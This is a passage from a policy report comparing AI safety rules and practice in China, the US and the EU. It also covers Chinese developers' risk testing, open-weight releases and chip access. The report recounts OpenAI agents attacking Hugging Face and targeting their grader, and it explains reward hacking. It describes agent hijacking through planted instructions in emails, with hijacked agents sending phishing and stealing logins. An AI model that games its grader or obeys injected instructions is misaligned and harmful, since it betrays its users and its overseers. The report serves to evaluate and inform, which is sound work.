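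Companies often respond before a rule takes effect. Ding and Anderson report that after the October proposal, Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot released models with weaker offensive cyber abilities, and Alibaba withheld the weights of its newest flagship. The companies may have had other reasons, since American companies had been restricting their most capable models for months. But a developer that expects to need the Commerce Ministry's approval has good reason to follow a proposed rule before it is binding.

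All of these cases concerned products, share sales or ownership. Stopping a training run would be different because officials would first have to know that it was dangerous. Through the filing system, the CAC learns of a model only when it is nearly ready for release, and Colville found that many Chinese developers have no whistleblowing policy. A large training run needs too many chips and too much power to hide easily from the state, and officials could inspect data centres or demand information, but they would still have to work out what the model could do.

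Beijing's willingness to intervene is more doubtful than its ability to. In the earlier cases it acted against financial risk, foreign access to data, private tutoring costs and the loss of technology to an American buyer. It accepted large losses for investors, then eased the pressure from 2022 as the economy weakened. Stopping a leading AI developer would do more economic harm, because AI is central to Beijing's hopes for growth. Beijing has the means to enforce a slowdown on Chinese companies, which matters for any agreement, but its record does not show that it would use them in response to catastrophic risk.

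### California, New York and the European Union

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious incidents. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI, and models that evade their developers' control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements.

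The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", requiring developers to test them and reduce the risks. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses such risk. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which explicitly covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

| | China | California | New York | EU |
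|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official clearance before public release | Needed for most chatbots | No | No | No |
| Binding duty to address catastrophic risk | No specific duty | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Usually 4 hours (cyber incidents) | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Main sanction | Suspension of the service | Fines | Fines | Fines; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |

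Chinese officials can delay a release, but the tests they require are mostly about content. Western laws address the relevant dangers but leave most of the judgement to companies. A developer in California writes its own safety plan, and no state official has to approve the plan or the model. The United States has no comparable federal law. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compared several places, including China, the United States and the EU, and found no commonly adopted safety standards for open-weight models in any of them.

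None of these laws does much about a model before release, as the attack on Hugging Face during an evaluation shows. China's filing rules would not have applied to a Chinese model at that stage. California requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, but no state official could have forbidden the test. After the attack, a Chinese developer would have had to tell the authorities within hours and a Californian one within days, but neither report would have been public.

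## How Chinese developers test and release their strongest models

Chinese rules do not require developers to test their models for weapons, hacking or loss-of-control risks. Most such testing is therefore voluntary, which makes it useful evidence of how seriously the developers take catastrophic risk. So far they have promised more than they have published, though some became more cautious about hacking in the second half of 2026.

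### Promises and compliance

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies from several countries, including China, promised to publish frameworks for assessing and managing severe risks from their models. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed a safety pledge through an industry alliance under CAICT. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the pledge as very close to the Seoul commitments. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes, repeated the pledge at WAIC in July 2025, with slightly more emphasis on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, by then China's best-known AI developer, was missing from this second round.

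In late 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them. Companies elsewhere had a patchy record too.

Z.ai, which had signed in Seoul under its earlier name, Zhipu, still had no published safety framework listed in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The index lists none for Alibaba or DeepSeek either. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares policies from 12 companies, including Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates, but none from China. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with a framework more than doubled during 2025, so Chinese developers were staying out of a practice that was spreading elsewhere.

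A company can take precautions without publishing them. The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some preparation for incidents and some protection against threats from models it uses internally. At Alibaba, both the team that builds the Qwen models and a separate security team work on safety. But the companies that made commitments in Seoul promised to publish their frameworks, and outsiders can't hold a company to a plan they haven't seen.

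The index also criticises all three Chinese developers for leaving extreme risks to government guidance, which it calls "complete passivity". This matters more because the government does not test for those risks.

The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. One of its 37 indicators rewards companies for endorsing a statement that calls for such a ban, and another rewards them for answering the institute's survey. Seven outside experts, including Yi Zeng of Renmin University in Beijing, graded the companies. They relied mainly on public information, so they could not always tell a secretive company from a careless one. The missing frameworks are better evidence than the grades because anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

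### Tests by Chinese researchers

In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the research group Concordia AI published a framework that Chinese developers could adopt. They also tested Chinese and foreign models in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, AI research without human control, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

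In each area the researchers defined a "yellow line", which is an early warning sign, and a "red line", which marks an intolerable danger. A model's position decides what its developer should do:

- Green zone: release the model and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow zone: strengthen the safeguards and control who can use the model.
- Red zone: suspend development, release or both.

Every recent model tested was in the green or yellow zone. The framework's red zone is more interesting than this result, because it means a state-backed Chinese institution has said in writing that there is a point at which developers should stop. However, no company has to follow the framework.

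The laboratory used Inspect, the testing software of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AI Frontiers considers the work a significant step for China, where researchers had previously paid little attention to strategic deception or to AI that could help spread weapons of mass destruction. But the laboratory builds its own models, so it has some incentive to find that development can safely continue. The tests also predate the 2026 models, which are much better at hacking, so the results do not show that current models are below the red lines.

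Concordia has since run its own monitoring platform. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, in four areas. Concordia gives each model a capability score, based on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score, based on tests such as whether it refuses harmful requests. It combines the two into a risk index. A model can therefore have a low index either because it has good safeguards or because it is too weak to do much harm.

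The table shows how much the highest index of any model had risen over the previous year.

| Area | Rise in the highest risk index |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | 50% |
| Biological risks | 38% |
| Hacking | 31% |
| Chemical risks | 17% |

Two American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, did best, with consistently low risk indices for their GPT and Claude models. The indices of DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell in every area except loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan had a steep rise in its index for biological risks. Loss-of-control risk rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI, so an American model could be as worrying as a Chinese one.

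Safeguards were weak across the industry. Concordia tried 31 jailbreaking methods, which are ways of wording a request so that a model ignores its safety training. Only 40% of the models scored above 80 out of 100 for resisting them. On one set of harmful biology questions, 35% of the models refused fewer than half. Only four models scored above 80 on a test of honesty. Concordia treats dishonesty as an early sign of loss-of-control risk because a dishonest model might hide what it can do.

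Many of these tests measure something easier than causing real harm. For example, the best score on a test of cyberattack knowledge rose from 68.9 to 88.0 in a year, but a model that knows how an attack works may still be unable to carry one out. The safety scores also apply only to models as their developers released them, and users can alter open-weight models afterward.

Concordia found in its report for the first quarter of 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but that safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched a second version of the platform at WAIC in July. In August, according to AI Safety in China, it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. If the new version scores models differently, the change in method may explain part of that rise, so comparing the August results with the 2025 percentages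 is risky.

Concordia could be tempted to exaggerate the danger, because it wants China and the West to cooperate on AI safety, or to go easy on Chinese developers, because it probably needs the goodwill of Chinese companies and officials. Its finding that GPT and Claude had the steadiest safety record suggests that it does not simply favour Chinese companies. Concordia also helped write the Shanghai framework and publishes AI Safety in China, so much of what English-speaking readers know about Chinese safety work comes from this one organisation.

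CAICT's tests do less to expose poor practice. ChinAI notes that companies register themselves for the tests, so a developer that expects to do badly can stay away.

### Are DeepSeek's agents 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions?

Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow malicious instructions, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. This is the most quoted American figure about Chinese AI safety. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, which in September 2025 compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 sets of tests.

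CAISI was testing "agent hijacking", in which an attacker, not the agent's user, hides the instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email or a website. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox might find a message telling it to send the user's passwords to a stranger. In CAISI's simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

The figure therefore measures how easily outsiders can make an agent act against its user, not how willing the model is to help a terrorist or how likely it is to escape control. It is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often the agents fail. DeepSeek's would fail in 12% of attempts if American agents failed in 1%, but in 60% if American agents failed in 5%.

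CAISI's jailbreaking test is more relevant to catastrophic misuse. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

The US government ran these tests and had an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented them as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Trump's AI Action Plan also instructs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. This is a reason to look for confirmation. Concordia provides some, having found that GPT and Claude resisted jailbreaking best.

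People still repeat the figure without its details. In the summary of *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, Remler (2026) writes that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than American ones. By then DeepSeek had released a newer model, V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) reported on that model's abilities and cost but gave no results on hijacking or jailbreaking. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from November 2025, also covered capabilities. Remler counted only three published American assessments of Chinese models by June 2026, all weeks or months late, so there were few newer results to cite instead.

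CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested a Chinese model's safeguards in much more detail. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks and used whichever worked best for each model and situation. None succeeded against GLM-5.2. The model also resisted for longer than other open-weight models when CAISI's software tailored attacks to each one, though not for as long as the closed American models. The figure of 12 therefore describes one DeepSeek model from 2025 and is a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

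GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were less consistent. It refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when the testers added a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software and stated no purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.

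CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, but it tested the American models with the extra filters that their developers apply to public services. This is a fair comparison of what a criminal could do with the models, since a criminal can download GLM-5.2 too. It is a less fair test of how careful Z.ai is, because CAISI did not test the service that Z.ai itself runs. Users can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so CAISI treats GLM-5.2's results as the least that a determined person could get from it.

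A model that refuses fewer requests can also help defenders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the attack by OpenAI's agents because guardrails kept leading American models from helping.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the model's hacking abilities. They published preliminary results on 23 July (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

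In the first test, ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The most serious result is for the model to run code of its own choosing on the target. K3 did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did it in 20 on average.

The second test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack a small, poorly defended company network on its own once someone had given it access. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the test was easier than many real attacks.

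K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models ran without their usual filters so that the testers could measure their full abilities. The scores therefore compare the models' hacking ability, not their developers' safeguards. The testers ran only a selection of cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted K3, and they did not report on biological weapons or loss of control.

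Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July as planned, according to Forkast. The release could add to the danger even if K3 was far behind the American models, because criminals often can't use the best of those models for hacking. Filters block many of their requests, and the developers can close their accounts. Someone who has downloaded K3 faces neither obstacle.

The British institute gave a related warning that month in a study of open-weight models. It said defenders have only "a short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the same safeguards, as quoted in Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic competes with open-weight developers, but Clark was reporting the institute's conclusion.

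### GLM-5.3

In mid-August Z.ai announced that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia said he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights (eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

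Z.ai had made the model good at this on purpose. It let GLM-5.3 practise cyber tasks in controlled environments and rewarded it for finding flaws. The model also became much better at exploiting them, which went beyond what Z.ai had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. These are the scores that Z.ai published:

| Model | CyberGym (finding flaws) | ExploitBench (building attacks) |
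|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% |
| Kimi K3 | not given | 32.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | not given | 24.4% |

Two months after releasing GLM-5.2, Z.ai had a model, GLM-5.3, that scored more than twice as high at building attacks. Z.ai reported the GLM-5.3 figures itself, but it had some reason to be honest about them because it was announcing a delay. The scores help explain why Z.ai was worried, but they don't measure how well its safeguards worked.

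During the two weeks, selected security companies tried the model in controlled environments while Z.ai tested and strengthened its safeguards. Z.ai said it had added protections that reject malicious requests but allow legitimate defensive testing. The restriction applied mainly to the weights, since the model was already on sale through Z.ai's subscriptions and API, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

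The protections matter most on Z.ai's own service, where the company can see how customers use the model. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would not be able to control how people changed or used the weights once they were public. Z.ai's partners could use the two weeks to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had the model, and those repairs would remain even if users later removed the model's improved refusals.

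OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter and require organisations to register before using their models that are best at exploiting security flaws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with such abilities would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He had a commercial reason to object to a free competitor, and OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face a month earlier. But Z.ai's admission about lost control largely supports his point.

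The delay was a small sacrifice for Z.ai. Moonshot had also left 11 days between launching K3 and publishing its weights, so Z.ai waited only about three days longer. Still, Z.ai had reason to avoid any delay because it was losing money, and a Bloomberg analyst quoted by eWeek called its finances "completely unsustainable". No Chinese rule required the delay. On the scale of regard for risk, Z.ai's decision fits a developer that is concerned and will make a small sacrifice, but will not give up open release.

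### DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot since the summer

Chinese developers are also working on reward hacking, a problem closer to loss of control. A model that earns a reward for completing tasks may find a way to collect the reward without doing the work, for example by tampering with the test that checks its answers. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried something similar when they targeted the system that graded them.

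In October 2026 AI Safety in China covered DeepSeek's methods for reducing reward hacking by agents. Z.ai looked for reward hacking while training GLM-5.3 and checked that its automatic graders accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one. Both companies would have commercial reasons to do this even if they cared nothing about catastrophe, because a model that cheats in training is less useful to customers. Their work could still reduce the danger, but it is weak evidence about their motives.

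The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had set up a new safety department. The department's importance will depend on whether it can delay a model that the rest of the company wants to release.

After the October export proposal, Moonshot limited its models' hacking abilities, but this came too late for K3, whose weights were already public.

### How Western developers compare

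The gap in published safety practice is mainly between three American developers and everyone else, including other Western companies. The Future of Life Institute gave these grades in July 2026:

| Developer | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | C+ | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI (US) | C | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | C | C+ | C | D |
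| Meta (US) | D+ | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (China) | D- | F | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- | F | D- | F |
| xAI (US) | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek (China) | F | F | F | F |
| Mistral (France) | F | F | F | F |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish more about dangerous abilities than any Chinese developer in the index and give outside testers more to examine, but a company that has a framework may not keep to it. The Future of Life Institute found that these three and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. It could not tell who inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the agreement of senior executives, and it criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule its safety advisers. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave every company it assessed a score below 25% for defining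 how much risk the company would accept, and found that most made almost no commitment to look for dangers they had not already listed. For loss of control, the frameworks mostly described research still to be done instead of safeguards. A Chinese developer that copied the best Western framework would therefore become more open about its testing but would still have no proven way to keep a much more capable model under control.

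## Whether China is seeking superintelligence, and how close it is

Weak safety practice at Chinese developers is most dangerous if those developers want to build superintelligence and are able to. Several of their founders say they want to build it, but the Chinese government's plans are mainly about using AI throughout the economy. In 2026 Chinese companies had enough computing power to follow American ones closely but far too little to overtake them.

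### What the government orders and funds

In August 2025 the State Council published its "AI Plus" plan, instructing ministries and local governments to bring AI into research, industry, consumer products, public services and administration. The plan's main targets are for the adoption rate of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. It sets no target for AGI or superintelligence.

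Remler notes that China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 puts AI first among its "frontier technologies", ahead of quantum computing and fusion. That makes AI a high priority, but a government might rank it first because it wants either better factories or superintelligence.

The leadership has shown some interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), the usual Chinese term for AGI. The term can also mean "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, and the Politburo did not say which it meant. The state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, uses the same term to mean AGI.

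### What the founders say they want

Company founders have been clearer about their goals. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told the company's developer conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive but was only a starting point, and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Yang Zhilin has described AGI as Moonshot's goal since he founded the company in 2023.

*The Imitation Trap*, an article in the newsletter AI Under Heaven, reports that Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek turned to AGI only after ChatGPT convinced him it was a good bet. His company had been looking for an ambitious project and had already considered nuclear fusion and air taxis. In 2024 he said China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate.

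Founders have commercial reasons to talk this way. Grand aims attract investors and researchers, and Alibaba sells the cloud computing that a superintelligence would need. American founders have the same reasons, and most people in Washington take them at their word. The statements are fair evidence that leading Chinese companies would build superintelligence if they could, but not that the government has committed to fund it.

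### Does Beijing want AGI, or AI in every factory?

Kyle Chan, who told Congress that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI, thinks Beijing mainly wants to spread AI through the economy. The AI Plus plan is good evidence for this view, and so is Beijing's attitude to chips. In January 2026 Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying it to protect Chinese chipmakers, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. A government that expected the first AGI to decide everything within a few years would probably have let them buy the chips.

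William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) think China has a serious AGI programme, and that Westerners miss it because they look only at large language models. They point to state-supported research on brain-inspired AI and on AI that learns by acting in the physical world, much of it in Wuhan. Remler, who doubted Chinese diplomats' professed lack of interest in AGI, argues that the Party treats advanced AI as essential to its military, political control, economy and influence abroad.

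Research programmes and plans show what officials hope for, and Qian warns that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements. The Wuhan work has not produced a system that competes with the best language models. But if one of these other approaches turned out to be the better route to AGI, China's shortage of chips might matter less, and the usual comparisons of language models would give little warning.

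The two views are largely compatible. Beijing can order AI into factories and hospitals while private companies pursue AGI mostly at their own expense, and this seems to best describe the situation in 2026. There is little public evidence of the kind of central crash programme Aschenbrenner expected, but the government supports the companies that might staff one. It could also change its priorities faster than it could build the chips such a programme would need.

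### What the military wants

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is preparing for what it calls "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI helps find targets, plan operations and direct large numbers of drones. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that uses DeepSeek's models to carry out support missions by itself. Researchers at a university in Xi'an said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job they said would take human planners 48 hours.

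None of this requires superintelligence. Remler therefore wants Washington to judge Chinese models by what they can do, regardless of how far ahead American models are. A Chinese system that can run a cyberattack on its own threatens the United States even if an American system can do it better. For the same reason, much of what the PLA wants from AI does not depend on who reaches the frontier first.

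Chinese military writers worry about controlling AI. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 CSET report by Sam Bresnick, draws on dozens of Chinese journal articles whose writers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for combat and feared that the systems could escalate a crisis. In July 2025, three writers in the PLA's newspaper warned that faulty humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately. The PLA also has political reasons to want weapons it can control, because it owes absolute loyalty to the Party.

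These writers want AI that commanders can rely on, so their concern is a reason to test weapons carefully and keep people in charge of them, but not to build less capable AI. Keeping people in charge also conflicts with the army's interest in speed, since an officer who has to approve each decision slows the system down. Open journals cannot show which consideration takes priority in classified programmes.

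### Four months or eight?

"Eight months behind" normally means that the best Chinese model performs about as well as the best American model did eight months earlier. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that this is separate from how long China will take to match today's best American model. Estimating that time requires forecasting chips, talent and how much AI itself will help researchers.

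Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on the index, about the same as the 144.9 scored by OpenAI's o4-mini from April of that year. Epoch has also compared open-weight models with closed ones and found a gap of about four months, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The same article covers a Mozilla report that put the gap at 4.4 months, using METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete.

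UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested only hacking. It found a gap of four to seven months for two Chinese models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

In May 2026 CAISI, the American testing centre, estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was eight months behind the frontier. It gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It scored the models with a method from school examinations, in which the chance of success on a task rises with the model's ability and falls with the task's difficulty. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. At that gap, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving.

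| Source | Gap in months | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 7 on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 |
| Epoch AI, reported by Tom's Hardware | 4 | Open-weight models and closed models |
| UK AISI | 4 to 7 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, on hacking only |
| CAISI | 8 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields |
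| McGuire | 8 | China and the United States; no method given |

McGuire published his figure in the same month that CAISI published its own, and he probably took it from CAISI. If so, the two figures should be counted as one estimate.

The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI found it close to GPT-5.5 on graduate-level science questions, at 90% against 96%, and level with it in one mathematics competition. But on a programming test that CAISI had never published, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Similarly, Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. He thinks Chinese developers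 may be training their models to do well on the public tests, perhaps without meaning to.

Epoch's two figures differ partly because one covers open-weight models and the other covers Chinese models. Meta's open-weight models were American, and some of the best Chinese models, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, are closed. The seven-month average also includes the early period when China was up to 14 months behind.

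Release dates distort the comparison too. American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly, so ChinaTalk would add about two months to Epoch's figure. But Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have excellent models it has not shown anyone (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*). He offered no evidence, and a company short of chips and income has strong reasons to sell its best models.

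The same Axios article cites Stanford's AI Index as suggesting that Chinese models have largely erased the American advantage. But scores can converge even when Chinese models are still months behind, particularly on easy tests where every leading model gets nearly full marks. For general ability in 2026, seven or eight months is a better estimate than four, because private tests are harder to prepare for. The shorter figures for hacking still matter because hacking is one of the abilities that make releasing open weights dangerous.

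The gap may have grown since. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) suggested that the gap could reach nine months. On one widely used index, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The firm that runs the index had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, so not all of the difference reflects a growing gap.

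### Is China making only 2% as much computing power?

McGuire says, without giving a source, that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity concerned about AI risk, says that America makes about 50 times as much as China, which is the same ratio. Both figures may come from the same estimate, so one doesn't necessarily confirm the other.

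Both figures measure production, but Chinese companies also use many chips made outside China. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. That puts the Chinese at about 6% of the American total. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. If Chinese chips supply the remaining third, they come to roughly 2% of the American total. This check is rough because it mixes a year's production with chips that companies already own, but it suggests that McGuire's figure is about right for what China makes and about a third of what Chinese developers can use.

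China's chipmakers have two main problems. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, and American and Dutch rules have kept those machines out of China since 2019. AI chips also need very fast memory. China cannot make enough of it, and American rules have barred China from importing it since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese memory in only about 16% of its 2026 AI chips and relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes for the rest.

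Blablová and Rahman (2025) found in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that Chinese hardware was improving on several measures but still faced major bottlenecks. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which helps it run less efficient chips, but Qian points out that this does not make up for a shortage of chips.

From past progress, IFP estimates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should produce a lead of about 13 months, or a little over three months per doubling. The same rule implies that an industry limited to China's own 2% would be about 18 months behind before it copied anything, which is the low end of the 18-to-24-month lead McGuire expects from tighter controls. The rule assumes that past trends continue, which they may not if AI begins to speed up its own development.

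### Bought, smuggled and rented chips

China gets American chips through several channels, according to 80,000 Hours. Chinese companies buy some legally, including more than a million Nvidia graphics cards in 2026. These cards are normally used for games and design, and they fall just below the limits in the export rules.

Smugglers also supply chips. One network replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth of chips. Enforcement can work. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began to require export permits, and China's imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

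Renting chips in foreign data centres is the largest channel. Until November 2026, American rules stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not stop those companies from using the same chips in a foreign data centre. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with 15 hard drives in each of their suitcases, because sending the training data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and take it home.

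The US Commerce Department tried to close this channel with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. As the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

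The threshold for "significant" is about the computing power of 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running for three months at 40% of their maximum speed, 750 H100s could perform about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around half of what DeepSeek-R1 took to train and a tenth of the largest known Chinese training run. Chinese companies can therefore still rent enough to experiment or serve some customers, but not enough at one site to train a new frontier model quickly. Linked data centres count as one site, so splitting a large job between them doesn't avoid the limit.

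The rule has gaps, however. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users, so officials will have to check that a company renting chips for recommendations is not training something else. Data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days, ending in February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also removes an earlier American control on exporting the weights of advanced models, which the government had never enforced.

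By late November, Tom's Hardware was citing reports that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and that Asian data centres had spare capacity. The rule was barely a week old, so earlier enforcement or nervousness among data centre owners may explain as much of this as the rule does.

All of these channels help Chinese developers keep up. To overtake American companies through them, China would have to obtain American chips faster than those companies do, while the US government controls the supply.

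### How much does distillation help?

Distillation is common and often legitimate. Developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools for it (CNAS, 2026). The dispute is over companies that collect a rival's outputs without permission. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

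The technique is valuable because leading developers now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and learns from what works. A follower can skip much of this trial and error by training on the finished answers. DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

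IFP estimates that a lack of chips should set China back 13 months, and that distillation recovers about six and a half of them. By the rule above, that has the same effect as quadrupling China's chips (two doublings). Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft similarly thinks the gap could almost double without distillation. The evidence behind IFP's estimate is scarce, and much of it comes from a few experiments like DeepSeek's.

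The researcher Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, strongly disagrees. He accepts that outputs from frontier models give a new model a good start in reasoning, but thinks they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress. China's large supply of skilled researchers and DeepSeek's own inventions for running models more cheaply give his view some support. But they don't explain how companies with a sixteenth of the computing power stay so close, because American companies can adopt published inventions too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* also concludes that ideas spreading from the leaders probably aren't enough for developers with less computing power to catch up.

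New defences against distillation may soon show whether Beren or IFP is right. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have reduced the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%, but it expects distillers to find ways round them. According to ChinaTalk, resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some also sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Customers can also still see a coding agent's actions even if its reasoning is hidden. Chinese progress should hardly slow if Beren is right, while the gap should widen considerably during 2027 if IFP is right. However, the new chip rule will make the effect of the defences hard to isolate.

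### What overtaking would require

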